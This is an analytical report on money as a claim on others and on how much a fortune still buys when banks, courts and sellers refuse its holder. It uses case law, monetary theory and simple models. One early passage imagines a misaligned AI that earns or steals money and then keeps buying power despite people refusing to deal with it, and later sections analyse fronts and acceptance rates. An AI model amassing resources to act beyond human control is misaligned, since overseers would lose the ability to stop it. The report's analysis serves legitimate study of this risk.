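# Money as a Claim: How Much Wealth Is Worth When Institutions Turn Hostile

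## What does it mean to call wealth a claim?

Much of a person's wealth consists of claims. A claim is an entitlement that yields goods only if some other party honors it. A bank balance is a promise by a bank, a share is an entry in a company's register, and a banknote is worth having only because sellers will accept it.

If a fortune consists mostly of claims, a person who has made enemies of the banks, the courts and the sellers may be able to get very little with it, however large it is. Such a person stands to lose purchasing power, the goods and labour that a sum of money can actually obtain. How much purchasing power remains once institutions have turned hostile is an open question, and this report calls that amount surviving purchasing power.

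### One household's wealth

Imagine a household with a cellar of food, the house above it, some banknotes in a drawer, a bank deposit and a few shares.

The food depends least on other people. The family can eat it without anyone's help, provided that others leave it alone. Even this condition may depend on the state. Thomas Hobbes, in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), held that property is itself an effect of the state, and that without a state a thing belongs to whoever gets it and "keepeth it by force". Adam Smith partly agreed. In *On the Revenue of the Sovereign or Commonwealth*, the fifth book of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that the owner of valuable property can sleep securely only under the protection of the magistrate. Still, the family needs others only to leave its cellar alone, not to perform an obligation.

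The house is similar as long as the family only wants to live in it. But to sell it or borrow against it, they need a buyer or a lender, and an office that will record the change. A house is a registered asset, meaning that its owner is whoever a record names, and the state usually keeps that record. Hobbes concluded that a subject's right in land excludes other subjects but not the sovereign.

Banknotes are a bearer asset, which in practice belongs to whoever holds it, so there is no record for an official to alter. But the family can use them to buy food only if a seller accepts them, and US law seldom requires that. The Federal Reserve's *Is it legal for a business in the United States to refuse cash...?* (2020) explains that no federal statute obliges a private business to take cash for goods or services, although a state law may. The notes' status as "legal tender" makes them a valid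 offer of payment for debts, taxes and public charges, but it does not oblige a baker to accept them for bread.

A bank deposit looks like stored cash but is legally a debt the bank owes the depositor. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Phoenix Bank v. Risley*, decided in 1884. At the outbreak of the American Civil War, a South Carolina bank had about $12,000 on deposit with the Phoenix Bank of New York, and in May 1861 it sold $10,000 of that balance to a buyer named Risley. Later in the war, the federal government moved to confiscate the balance. Its papers described a quantity of cash, in language the Court said would also have suited 1,200 horses, and the Phoenix Bank paid. Risley then sued for his $10,000 and won, so the bank had to pay twice. The cash in the vault belonged to the Phoenix Bank, while the depositor owned a debt that nobody had seized. The government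 could have seized the debt simply by serving notice on the bank that it must answer for the debt to the court. A depositor is therefore fairly safe from theft of the bank's cash but quite exposed to a proper legal notice served on the bank.

Shares work much the same way. The household's broker is a custodian, a firm that holds an asset or its record on the owner's behalf. The family needs the broker, the company and a buyer before it can use the shares to pay for groceries. The Court in *Phoenix Bank* cited an earlier case about railroad stock, where it had held that the proper way to seize shares was to notify the right officer of the company. It also recalled a creditor of the city of Alexandria who had the evidence of his rights in his pocket, where no marshal could reach it. The government could still have taken his claim by notifying the city.

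For comparison with this household, the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026), a summary of the national balance sheet, put the assets of American households and nonprofit organisations at $217.8 trillion at the end of June 2026. About 70% of that, or $153.5 trillion, was in financial assets. These included $74.0 trillion in company shares and $20.3 trillion in deposits and money market funds, compared with $49.8 trillion in owner-occupied homes. They also included $16.8 trillion of equity in unincorporated businesses, whose owners may well work on the premises and hold the keys. Leaving that equity out of the financial total lowers the share to about 63%. Higher-income households hold most of the equities, so claims probably make up more of a large fortune than the average suggests.

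An owner can use the nonfinancial assets, most of which are houses, directly. But to exchange them, he needs other people who want them. For example, a sack of flour buys shoes only if a shoemaker wants flour.

### Hobbes and Smith on riches and power

In *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined a man's power as his present means to obtain some future good. He counted riches among the instrumental powers, which people acquire and then use to acquire more, but with a condition that later writers tend to omit when they quote him. "Riches joyned with liberality, is Power", he wrote, because generous spending procures friends and servants. A rich man who keeps his money to himself has nobody to defend him, and his riches make him a target for the envious. On this account, the power of wealth lies in the people it has won over.

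Smith took up Hobbes's remark in a paragraph he added to the third edition of *The Wealth of Nations*, in the Book I chapter *Of the Real and Nominal Price of Commodities*. He shortened it to the statement that wealth is power, and then corrected it. Someone who inherits a great fortune does not necessarily inherit any political power, civil or military. The fortune may give him the means of acquiring both, but it directly conveys "the power of purchasing", a command over the labour, or the produce of labour, "which is then in the market". A fortune therefore commands only what other people have put up for sale, a limit that matters a good deal for an owner with enemies.

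With Hobbes's condition restored, the two men are closer than Smith's correction implies. Both thought that riches become power over people through a further step, and Smith gave a vivid case of it in his later discussion of justice. A Tartar chief with vast herds has no manufactured goods to spend them on, so he feeds a thousand men. They depend on him entirely, and they must obey him in war. A rich man in a commercial society may support just as many people through his spending and be unable to command a dozen, because each of them gives him an equivalent for what he pays and can find another customer. (Smith added that the authority of fortune remains very great even there.)

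The chief's advantage comes from the form of his wealth as well as its size. He owns livestock, which can feed his followers without the help of a bank, and he had already used his wealth to raise an army before any quarrel began. Conversion here means turning claims into things that stay useful without the original institutions, such as equipment, skills or allies. A holder who has already converted his wealth has less to fear if institutions refuse to honor his claims.

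### The argument and its two readings

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Wealth consists largely of claims.
2. A claim yields goods only if other parties cooperate.
3. Those parties can refuse.
4. Therefore wealth fails against those parties.

The American figures support the first premise reasonably well for one rich country, and the second is true by definition. The third needs more care because, although somebody could refuse at every point in the household's case, refusing has consequences. A shopkeeper who turns a customer away loses a sale. A bank that will not pay a depositor is in default, and a court may make it pay, as happened to the Phoenix Bank. In ordinary times, when one party refuses, another comes in on the owner's side. So the argument holds only if many parties refuse together, or if the refusal comes from those the others rely on, above all the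 courts.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "fails" could mean two things. On the strong reading, the holder's money buys nothing once the institutions refuse. On the weak reading, the holder loses some wealth outright, sells the rest for less than it is worth, and pays more than other people do, but still has something left.

The premises do not establish the strong reading. They show that any given party can refuse, but the strong reading requires every party to refuse, along every route from the holder's assets to the goods he wants. If even one seller is willing to trade, and the holder can pay in a form that seller can use, the strong reading fails for whatever that seller offers. The weak reading is much easier to defend, but it turns a question of principle into a question of how much the holder keeps. A 98% loss would leave the owner of a modest estate close to destitute,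 but someone who started with a billion dollars would still have $20 million, enough to hire a good many people.

The difference matters for a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, because it might earn or steal a large sum of money before anyone acted against it. On the strong reading, people could make the money useless by refusing to deal with the AI. On the weak reading, their refusal would only make its purchases fewer and more expensive.

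### Three kinds of hostility

So far "hostile" has covered several situations that call for different responses from the owner, and it helps to keep them apart.

Institutions are hostile to an asset when they reject it no matter who holds it. The plainest case is demonetisation, in which a state withdraws legal validity from notes or coins already in circulation. Hobbes wrote in *Of Common-Wealth* that coin valued for its stamp rather than its metal works only at home, where a change in the laws can lower its value, whereas no single state can alter the value of gold and silver. The Confiscation Act that the United States Congress passed in August 1861 was similarly hostile to particular objects. As the Supreme Court later read it, the Act applied to tangible property used in the rebellion with the owner's consent, whether or not the owner was guilty. An owner who sees this kind of hostility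 coming can protect himself by holding something else.

Hostility to a holder does not affect the asset itself. A neighbour can still buy bread with identical notes, but banks, courts or sellers will not deal with this particular person, firm, state or AI system, known here as an excluded holder. Swapping one asset for another does little to help. The holder's natural recourse is a front, a person or firm that holds or buys in its own name for someone else. Without one, the holder depends on the acceptance rate, the share of otherwise willing sellers who will still deal with it. Exclusion is therefore a matter of degree, and a holder refused by nine sellers in ten may still get what it needs from the tenth.

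An institution hostile to free purchase restricts buying itself. It distributes goods by ration, allotment or command, so people can't have whatever they can pay for. Hobbes gave the sovereign a power of this general kind, the right to decide where and in what goods subjects may trade abroad, and what forms make their contracts valid. Under such restrictions, a sound currency and a clean name are of limited use. Buying through a front doesn't help much either, because the front is subject to the same ration.

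### A rule for counting what survives

Anyone who takes the weak reading seriously has to put a figure on the discount. The rule below is this report's own bookkeeping device and has no standing in the economic literature:

S = W × k × (1 − d) / (1 + p)

S is surviving purchasing power, measured at ordinary market prices. W is nominal wealth, the market value of the holdings before hostility began. The variable k is the share of that wealth the holder can still reach. The liquidation discount, d, is the fraction of the market price that an excluded holder gives up when selling. The exclusion premium, p, is the extra he pays when buying, as a fraction of the market price.

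Suppose a holder has 100 and institutions freeze all but 40 of it, so k is 0.4. He sells the 40 at a 20% discount and receives 32. Sellers then charge him 50% more than they charge everyone else, so his 32 buys only what about 21 (32 / 1.5) would have bought before. He has lost nearly four fifths of his purchasing power, though the largest single loss, the freeze, was 60%.

The freeze costs the holder more here than the bad prices do. If he could have reached all his wealth, he would have kept about 53 at the same discount and premium. Without the freeze, sellers would have had to charge him 3.75 times the market price to leave him with 21. The rule also shows that the strong reading is demanding, because S is zero only if the holder can't reach any of his wealth or gets nothing for what he sells. Otherwise, S approaches zero only as the premium rises without limit.

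Because k and d differ between assets (banknotes need no sale, so their discount is zero), the rule has to be applied to each asset in a mixed fortune separately and the results added up. It doesn't cover food that the household means to eat. The three rates also affect one another. A front may bring frozen wealth back within reach but take a fee, which lowers what the holder receives or raises what he pays. Someone with a great deal to spend may run out of the cheapest willing sellers and face a higher premium on each further purchase. W itself also changes with market prices. The Federal Reserve recorded a $10.7 trillion rise in the value of household equities in the second quarter of 2026, most of it from higher share prices.

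The most serious restriction is that the rule holds only for goods that are on sale. If nobody offers a thing, there is no market price for the premium to exceed, and using a very large p would wrongly treat a refusal to sell as a high price. Goods can be missing because a state has rationed them, or because nobody makes them any more. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, an essay in favour of letting AI systems own property, relies on the second possibility. He argues that where violent expropriation becomes normal, even an owner whose holdings nobody has touched will find little to buy, because other people stop working and investing. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP, he concludes that AI systems with property would have reason not to rob or kill humans, since doing so would undermine a system that is valuable to them. That conclusion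 holds only while the AI systems want things that they must buy from others. His point about production is more general, and the rule doesn't account for it. For the untouched owner k is 1 and d is 0, so with p left at zero the formula would give him his whole fortune, however little there was to buy. Anyone who applies it therefore has to check first that the goods exist.

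## What makes money worth something?

A baker accepts a banknote because he expects other sellers to accept it from him, and they accept it for the same reason. Economists have disagreed for well over a century about what sustains these expectations. The disagreement matters to anyone with enemies because the theories differ on who would have to refuse the money before it lost its value.

### Goods that sell easily

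The Austrian economist Carl Menger, in *On the Origins of Money* (1892), asked why people hand over useful goods for metal disks they have no use for. He began with saleableness, his term for how readily an owner can sell a thing when he chooses for roughly the going price. Someone selling corn or cotton on an organised market loses a few pence at most. Someone with a large quantity of silk loses a considerable percentage, and someone who has to sell astronomical instruments or Sanskrit writings loses far more. Anyone who has to sell in a hurry therefore takes a liquidation discount, and exclusion adds to it.

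Suppose an instrument maker wants bread. He may wait years for a baker who wants a telescope, so he does better to trade the telescope for salt, which he doesn't need but almost anyone will take. His neighbours see that this works and copy him. Over time, traders settle on a few goods that keep well, cost little to transport and find buyers everywhere, and accepting them becomes a habit. Menger held that this happened "without convention, without legal compulsion", as each trader followed his own interest. The Mises Institute's introduction to his essay quotes him as writing that money "has not been generated by law".

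His historical evidence for this was thin. He argued that people would have remembered a law or agreement that founded money, and that no monument records one, but few records survive from those times. Modern cases support him better. Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, in *What is Money?* (2011), mention the cigarettes that circulated in a prisoner-of-war camp and the tinned mackerel that circulates in American prisons. They also point out that many currency laws exist to stop people from creating rival monies, which would be odd if only the state could create one. These cases show that money can arise without law, but not that it always did.

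On Menger's account, money loses its value when buyers in general stop wanting it. He listed six conditions that decide how saleable a good is in a given market. Five concern the market itself, such as how many people want the good, how much they can pay and how scarce it is. Only the sixth concerns the limits that politics and society place on exchange. A hostile state can tighten those limits, and perhaps frighten people into wanting gold less, but jewellers and manufacturers will still have a use for it. Paper money has almost no demand of this kind. Menger mentioned paper only as a document that represents coin, so his account is less useful for modern banknotes, which don't represent coin.

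### Whatever the pay office takes

The German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp wrote in *The State Theory of Money* (1924, first published in German in 1905) that "money is a creature of law". Knapp thought that paper money, which his contemporaries regarded as a degenerate form, was the key to understanding the other forms. His test for a state's money was whether the state's own pay offices accept it. He rejected the test of whether the law compels everyone to accept it, under which American dollar notes would not be money, since a baker may refuse them. *The Contributions of Knapp and Innes to the Chartalist Theory of Money* quotes John Maynard Keynes's later version of the idea, in which the state writes the description and money is "the thing which answers to the description".

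In Knapp's theory, the law fixes only a note's validity, meaning the number of units of debt it discharges. He held that a rise in prices does not change this validity. A state can thus guarantee that a hundred-mark note will always settle a hundred marks of tax without guaranteeing that it will buy a loaf of bread. The theory does not cover purchasing power, which is what an owner with enemies cares about.

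The tax argument is an attempt to close that gap. Smit and colleagues illustrate it with an island where a strong man called Alex prints a paper currency, the Lex, and hands it out. He announces that everyone must give him back 50 Lex at the end of each year or get a lash with a cane. Because 50 Lex spare a person the lash, everyone needs that many by the end of the year, whatever they think of the currency. Anyone who runs short will sell goods to get more, and anyone with more than 50 can buy goods with the rest. Something like this happened in France under the regency for Louis XV, when a decree required people to pay their taxes in John Law's new notes.

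The argument explains why people want some of the currency, but not how much it will buy. If a hundred islanders owe Alex 5,000 Lex a year in tax between them and he prints 500,000, most of the notes aren't needed for tax. Zimbabwe's government paid its soldiers in Zimbabwean dollars, accepted them for income tax, banned other currencies and made it illegal to refuse its own. Smit and colleagues cite this to explain why the currency was still money in 2009, with inflation in the millions of percent. The government had kept people using the notes for a time but could not control how much they would buy, and it abandoned the currency that year.

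Ludwig von Mises, an economist of Menger's school, went further and called the idea of money as a creature of the state "clearly untenable". In *The Theory of Money and Credit*, he argued that official attempts to override the market must fail wherever private enterprise runs production and distribution. But he accepted that they could succeed in a socialist state that organised both centrally. That exception is very important here, because such a state can also decide who gets the goods.

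For Knapp, money fails when the pay office stops accepting it, and the state can make that happen by itself. He does not seem to have had a hostile state in mind. In his outline of the theory, the state always accepts its own pieces in payment and abolishes them only when it introduces others of equivalent denomination.

### Money as somebody's debt

Credit theorists explain money as a form of debt rather than as a commodity. "Credit and credit alone is money", wrote Alfred Mitchell Innes, a British diplomat who published two articles on the subject in 1913 and 1914. The philosopher Asya Passinsky, who quotes him in *Cryptocurrency* (2024), explains the theory with a story from the anthropologist David Graeber. Henry takes a pair of shoes from Joshua and gives him an IOU. Joshua uses the IOU to settle his own debt to Sheila, Sheila passes it to Lola, and Henry now owes Lola. Henry's promise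 has worked as money even though nobody wanted the paper for itself.

On this view a dollar is a unit for measuring debts, as a centimetre is a unit for measuring lengths, which is why Mitchell Innes said that no eye had ever seen one. The sociologist Geoffrey Ingham likewise argued in *The Nature of Money* (2004) that people need a unit of account, a common unit for stating debts and prices, before any object can serve as payment.

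The IOU becomes worthless if Henry can't pay, if he won't, or if people doubt that the signature is his. Graeber doubted that such private notes had ever become a full currency. Knapp and Keynes put the state in Henry's place, arguing that people who would never trust Henry can trust the state to accept its own notes as payment for taxes.

Of the three theories, the credit theory best supports the argument that wealth fails against hostile parties, because it identifies a single party, the debtor, whose refusal is enough to make wealth fail. But it doesn't describe every part of a fortune equally well. A bank deposit has a debtor, as the Phoenix Bank discovered when it had to pay twice. A gold coin has no debtor, so Menger's account suits it better. A dollar note has one only in a limited sense, since the government's only obligation to the bearer is to accept the note as payment for what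 he owes the government.

### Collective acceptance or private incentive

A piece of paper can become money, or stop being money, without any physical change, so philosophers have asked what kind of thing money is. John Searle answered with a formula in his 1995 book *The Construction of Social Reality*: "X counts as Y in C". Frank Hindriks repeats Searle's example in *The Social Ontology of Money* (2024): a note from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) has the status of money (Y) in the United States (C).

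The most important words here are "counts as." Searle imagined a tribe that builds a wall around its territory, bulky enough to keep strangers out. Over the years the wall crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step across, yet the neighbours still stay on their own side. The stones keep them out only because people collectively assign them the status of a boundary. Searle called facts like this institutional facts. A status of this kind brings rights and duties with it, such as the right to pay a debt with a dollar bill.

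Searle also held that the acceptance behind such facts is collective, in the strong sense that people share an intention. Louis Larue, in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* (2022), compares two strangers who happen to walk side by side with two friends taking a walk together. Their legs move in the same way, but only the friends share an intention. For Searle, money requires this kind of shared intention and lasts as long as people keep recognising it.

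Smit and colleagues think that none of this is necessary. They replace Searle's formula with "S is incentivised to act in manner Z towards X". On this account, a traffic light is an object that drivers have reason to stop at when it is red, and money is whatever people have reason to acquire in order to exchange it.

Their main example is another island, where Alex, Bob and Carol live by barter and nobody smokes. Alex announces that he will trade three shirts for twenty cigarettes instead of a chicken, and that he will always accept cigarettes from now on. He may even spend time making a fine cigarette case to show that he means it. Bob now has a reason to accept cigarettes from Carol, because he can exchange them for shirts. Once Bob and Carol both accept them, Alex has a stronger reason to keep his word. Money has appeared without a shared intention at any stage. The source of the incentive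 doesn't matter either, because Alex could have started the same process by demanding a cigarette a month and threatening to punish anyone who didn't pay.

Searle replied that incentives cannot fully explain institutions, since a crew that rows in time has solved a coordination problem without creating an institution. Larue adds that an account of how money arose does not settle what money is. Both replies have some force against the incentive account as a definition, but that account still seems the better of the two as a guide to what a hostile institution would have to do. A shopkeeper may think a currency illegitimate and still take it because his landlord will. If an official declares the currency void but attaches no penalty to accepting it, the shopkeeper has little reason to stop. The Great Khan's paper money carried seals and signatures that identified it, but people had reason to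 take it because of the penalty for refusing. Marco Polo, whom Smit and colleagues quote, reported that nobody in the Khan's dominions dared refuse it "at the peril of his life".

### Blips on a disk

Bank balances caused trouble for Searle's formula. He had written that even a "blip on a computer disk" could be the X that counts as money. In Smith and Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), an exchange named after Searle's book, the philosopher Barry Smith challenged him to try buying something with a blip. Smith argued that a blip records money, as a deed records ownership and an IOU records a debt. Apart from the record, there is no physical object for the status of money to attach to.

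Searle rejected most of Smith's criticisms but accepted this one. He agreed that magnetic traces and credit cards represent money but are not money themselves. He later described money as a power "to buy, pay and close debts", which a person can have without holding any object. Hindriks finds this mysterious because Searle's theory is about giving a status to things, and here the status no longer belongs to any thing. He suggests that, at least in some cases, money is a property of a person, a form of social power, rather than an object.

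In March 2010, notes and coins made up only about a tenth of the American money stock, some $872 billion out of $8.5 trillion. The rest was records, and Smit and colleagues argue that notes and coins are only records too. They point out that governments replace mutilated banknotes, which would make little sense if the paper itself were valuable. Larue answers that a damaged record has not been destroyed, and that if every bank lost every record, the money would disappear. He cites the customers who lost their bitcoins when the Mt. Gox exchange collapsed. They are a poor example, because customers of an exchange have a claim on a custodian, and they can lose that claim whatever happens to the coins. But Larue is right that, in practice, a depositor will have great difficulty getting paid if neither he nor his bank has a record of the deposit.

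If banknotes and bank balances are both records of what someone can buy, the important difference is who keeps them. A family with banknotes in a drawer keeps its own record, while a depositor's record is kept by the bank, which can change it without his consent.

### Bitcoin as a test case

The theories can be compared on cryptocurrency, a form of money that their founders never saw. A bitcoin is an entry on a shared digital ledger. Participants across a network validate each transfer, and the software limits how quickly new coins appear. Passinsky concludes that such a coin is neither a commodity nor a credit.

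A commodity, as she defines it, is a material thing with some use apart from exchange. A banknote qualifies because it can serve as scrap paper, but a bitcoin is not material and has no use except exchange. Bitcoin also doesn't fit the credit theory, which holds that money is a relation between a debtor and a creditor. A bitcoin behaves more like a thing, because it comes into existence at a certain moment, persists and passes from owner to owner. Knapp's followers have a further difficulty, because private individuals created bitcoin without any decree. El Salvador was the first state to make it legal tender, in 2021, more than twelve years after the first bitcoins appeared. By March 2023 there were over 22,000 cryptocurrencies, with a combined value above $1 trillion. So a thing can acquire a price, and buy goods from at least some sellers, without a state behind it.

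Passinsky proposes a hybrid account, in which every piece of money combines some matter with a claim. A dollar bill combines printed paper with a legal claim on the US government, and a bitcoin combines blocks of data with a social claim on the other members of the bitcoin community. This makes the classification tidier, but the social claim is weak. Henry defaults if he won't honour his IOU, and a bank defaults if it won't pay a depositor. But a bitcoin user who declines to take a coin breaks no promise, and the holder can only look for somebody else. What she calls a credit with the community looks very much like the general willingness to accept that Menger described.

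Some economists deny that bitcoin is money because most of its holders are speculating. Larue replies that people speculate in dollars too. For an excluded holder, the label matters less than how many sellers accept bitcoin, and still far fewer accept it than accept dollars or euros. To buy most things, he must first find someone who will exchange his bitcoin for ordinary money.

### Can one party switch money off?

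In all these accounts, except the strictest reading of Knapp, money depends on whether other people will accept it. The fact that people can always withdraw their acceptance does not show that money is powerless. Money would fail if everyone refused it, but that does not mean any one person can make it fail by refusing, just as no single speaker can abolish English by giving it up.

An invented example shows why. Imagine a town with a thousand sellers of equal size. Each can barter his goods for something worth 40 to him, or sell them for money and get something worth 100, provided the next seller he meets accepts the money. If a share q of the town accepts money, he can expect 100 × q from selling for it, so he prefers money as long as q is above 0.4. If fifty sellers refuse money, q falls to 0.95. The others still expect 95 and keep accepting money, while the fifty get only 40 from barter.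 The others would have a reason to follow only if more than six hundred refused together. Smit and colleagues likewise argue that people who own money lose their wealth if they abandon it alone, and that it makes no difference if people who own none abandon it.

A state, however, has far more influence over a currency than one seller among a thousand. Suppose 30 of every 100 notes people spend go to the state, mostly as taxes, and it stops accepting them. A seller's expected return drops to 70, and he still prefers money to barter. Suppose instead that the state keeps accepting the notes but punishes sellers who do the same, at an average cost to them of 40 each time. He expects 60 and still prefers money. If the state does both, he expects 30, barter is better, and the currency collapses. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show how a large party with the power to punish might make a currency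 collapse when no ordinary seller could.

Smit and colleagues say that the Lex could keep circulating after Alex died, because by then the islanders would have their own reasons to use it. Several real currencies have outlasted the states that issued them. But a hostile issuer could be a greater threat to a currency than the loss of its issuer. If Alex lived and caned everyone he caught with a Lex, its convenience might not be enough to keep the islanders using it.

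Whether one party can cancel a holder's money depends on what he holds. A bank can refuse on its own to honour a deposit, at least until a court intervenes. A state can perhaps make its own notes worthless, but this would badly hurt everyone else who uses them. No single government can do the same to gold. An institution in a dispute with one holder will usually prefer to leave the currency alone and ask sellers to turn him away. But sellers then have a reason to ignore the request, because everyone else will still accept his money.

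## Can good money be worthless to one holder?

When the Zimbabwean dollar collapsed, everyone who held it lost. If a fugitive's euro banknotes become worthless to him, they are worthless only while he holds them, and they regain their full value as soon as he manages to pass them to someone else.

The two failures also spread differently. In the town of a thousand sellers described earlier, money collapses if just over six hundred refuse it together. But even if 999 of them refused the fugitive, the last would still gain by selling to him, because his notes would be ordinary notes once in the seller's till.

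Anyone who wants to exclude a person therefore has to keep giving sellers a reason to refuse, usually a penalty. Suppose a baker makes a profit of 2 on a sale and the fine for serving a fugitive is 500. The baker does better to refuse if an official has more than a 0.4% chance of finding out. A state can probably reach that threshold easily, but only if the baker can recognise the fugitive or an official can later work out who paid.

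### Coins, notes and deposits in the wrong hands

The commodity, state and credit theories of money all deal with currencies rather than with people, but each has implications for an excluded holder.

On Menger's account, a gold coin is valuable because many people want gold. They still want it when the coin's owner is excluded, but he can reach only some of them, as if he had taken the coin to a village with few buyers. He should still be able to sell it, but at a worse price. The same should be true of his banknotes as long as people in general accept notes. His deposit is much harder to sell, since a buyer would get nothing unless the bank agreed to pay.

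Knapp asked whether the state's pay office accepts a piece of money, which tests the piece and not the person who brings it. The excluded holder's coins and notes both pass this test. If the office turns him away in person, he may have trouble paying his own taxes, but the next holder of the same notes will not. If he holds a deposit instead, he has no coin or note to hand over and must rely on the bank to make the transfer.

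The credit theory distinguishes most sharply between gold coins, banknotes and bank deposits. A gold coin has no debtor who could refuse to pay, and an excluded holder can pass a banknote to someone its issuer would not refuse. But a bank knows who its depositor is and can refuse to pay him alone.

The theories agree that the deposit is the weakest of the three. They also agree, for different reasons, that coins and notes keep much of their value if the holder can pass them on. The law partly determines whether he can, because sellers will be wary of a note that somebody might later take back from them.

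### Why the law lets stolen notes pass

An ordinary contractual right belongs to a particular party, and a copy of the contract gives a stranger no rights under it. But as *from contracts to money* (2006), a commentary on the early law of banknotes, explains, the right to payment on a banknote has "merged" into the paper, so whoever hands over the paper hands over the right.

This alone would not make notes safe to accept. Someone who buys a stolen watch usually has to give it back, because the thief had no title to sell. If banknotes followed the same rule, a careful baker would have to ask each customer where he got his note, and where the person before him got it. A note may change hands dozens of times, so few people would bother with notes.

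The English courts dealt with this problem in *Miller v Race* (1758). On 11 December 1756, William Finney posted a Bank of England note for £21 10s to a man in Chipping Norton. A robber took it from the mail that night. The next day an innkeeper named Miller accepted it in the ordinary course of business from a guest who looked like a gentleman. Finney had the Bank stop payment, and when Miller presented the note, a clerk named Race refused to pay it or give it back.

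Race's lawyer argued that the note still belonged to Finney and that nobody could acquire a right to it through a robber. The court ruled for Miller. Lord Mansfield, giving its judgment, said the argument compared banknotes to things they did not resemble. People treated notes "as money, as cash", he said, and trade would suffer if the law did not. Scotland's Court of Session had reached a similar result in 1749, in *Crawfurd v Royal Bank*. That case concerned vindication, the remedy by which an owner recovers his property from whoever has it. Reid (2016) discusses this remedy in *Banknotes and their vindication in eighteenth-century Scotland*.

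These decisions protect anyone who honestly accepts a note, but they also help the person who pays with it. A seller who doesn't have to investigate a note has little reason to investigate the customer, which benefits a fugitive whether he stole his money or earned it.

This protection belongs to the seller, however, not to the thief. According to a digest of *Miller v Race*, Mansfield said that an owner can sue for stolen money "before money has passed in currency", so a fugitive with stolen notes can lose them at any time until he spends them. Mansfield also said that collusion with the robber would have changed the result, and that a note for £1,000 "might have been suspicious". Finney's note was about a forty-sixth of that size. A seller's freedom to accept money without asking questions therefore worked best for small payments between strangers, which seriously restricts someone trying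 to spend a fortune.

### Money as a record of conduct

Perhaps sellers seldom ask about a buyer's past because money makes asking unnecessary. In *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, a less technical version of his paper "Money is Memory", Kocherlakota (1998) imagines that John has apples and wants bananas. Paul wants the apples but has no bananas, so he gives John money, which John spends on George's bananas. In Kocherlakota's interpretation, John has in effect given Paul the apples as a gift, and George can tell from the money that he did.

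Kocherlakota then takes the money away and gives everyone a complete history of past transactions. Each person has an imaginary balance that rises when he gives something and falls when he receives something. George can look at John's balance and hand over the bananas just as before. Kocherlakota showed that, in three standard models of money, people could achieve anything with such a history that they could achieve with money, without any new means of enforcing contracts. He concluded that money's only technological role is to keep a record.

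For an excluded holder, the important difference is that money records very little about its holder's past. If George knew John's full history, he would know about the apples, but he would also know if John had robbed someone on the way to the market. A banknote doesn't show him John's name or crimes. Kocherlakota gives a milder example in a footnote. A health insurer that knew a customer's entire history of medical purchases might infer a genetic predisposition to heart disease and refuse to cover him. The amount of money he holds would not normally reveal enough for the insurer to infer this.

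Money doesn't reliably record even the gift, since a thief has the notes without having given anybody any apples. In *Liquidity*, a survey of modern monetary theory, Lagos, Rocheteau and Wright (2017) note that sellers don't care whether a buyer got his money fairly or stole it, provided others will accept it from them. This counts against treating a banknote as proof of good conduct, but it strengthens the conclusion about exclusion, because the seller is relying on the next seller rather than on the buyer's character.

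Small communities can often do without money because their members remember who has helped whom. Andolfatto (2011), in *Fiat money in theory and in Somalia*, observes that this memory seems to break down in large groups, where money takes its place. An outcast in a village may get nothing from neighbours who all know what he did, while a stranger in a city can buy lunch. Lagos and colleagues make the same point formally with a basic model in which credit can do everything money does, and do it better, if people always detect and punish broken promises. Money is therefore useful in the model only where the record of people's behaviour has gaps, and those gaps also allow an excluded holder to spend it.

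Excluding a holder is easier when payments pass through a bank, because the bank records names as well as sums and can refuse payments from a particular person. But the record may be out of date. *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment* (Kocherlakota and Wallace, 1996) studies an economy that uses money alongside a public record of everyone's past actions, which is updated only after an average lag. Until the record is updated, sellers will treat a newly excluded holder like anyone else.

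### What refusal costs

Economists can use search models of money to estimate roughly how much a holder loses when others refuse his money. In these models, people meet in pairs at random, and each decides whether to accept what the other offers. Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright developed an early version in 1989 with three types of people, none of whom makes the good he wants to consume. Some accept a good they have no use for, even one that costs more to store, because it is easier to trade for what they want. An excluded holder has the same reason to prefer assets he can pass on to others over assets that pay a good return.

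Later papers added a government. Wallace and Aiyagari (1995), in *Government Transaction Policy, the Medium of Exchange, and Welfare*, asked which rules about what the government accepts would leave its paper money as the only medium of exchange. In their example, the government has to favour its own money. This removes a bad outcome in which nobody uses money, but also a better monetary outcome. Li and Wright (1998), in *Government transaction policy, media of exchange, and prices*, treated the government as a group of traders who meet others at random like everyone else but follow fixed rules about what they accept and at what price. The effect on private traders depends on, among other things, the size of the government and how well private traders can manage with barter or foreign currency.

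In both papers, the government's rule for refusing an object is the same whoever offers it. A model of exclusion has to make refusal depend on the buyer.

A simplified version of the equation that Lagos and colleagues use for a buyer gives the value of one unit of money to him. Each year he meets β sellers who have what he wants, and a share a of them, the acceptance rate, will deal with him. The good he buys is worth u to him. Waiting reduces his money's value to him at a yearly rate ρ, which combines his impatience with the rate at which the authorities seize holdings like his.

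Let V be the value of holding the unit. Successful purchases arrive at a rate of β × a a year. Each gives him u and costs him the unit, so he gains u − V. In a steady state, the expected gain from purchases must equal the cost of waiting:

ρ × V = β × a × (u − V)

Solving for V gives:

V = β × a × u / (ρ + β × a)

This leaves out barter and any interest on the money, and it assumes that a holder who has spent or lost his unit can't earn another. The last assumption is unrealistic for most people but may hold for a fugitive.

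If the holder is perfectly patient and seizure is the only danger, V / u is the probability that he finds a willing seller before the authorities seize his money. The table assumes ten suitable meetings a year and compares two holders. The patient one has a ρ of 0.05, about what an ordinary saver might lose by waiting. The hunted one has a ρ of 5. If nearly all of that is the risk of seizure, he can expect to keep his money for about ten weeks.

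| Acceptance rate | Average wait for a willing seller | Value kept by patient holder | Value kept by hunted holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 weeks | 99.5% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 1 year | 95% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 10 years | 67% | 2% |

When nine in ten sellers refuse a patient holder, he loses less than 5% of what his money was worth to him. A hunted holder, whose money somebody else is looking for, loses three quarters of its value under the same refusals. Even if every seller accepts him, he is no better off than a patient holder whom 99 in 100 refuse. Refusal mainly delays a patient holder, but it can make a hunted holder's money nearly worthless to him.

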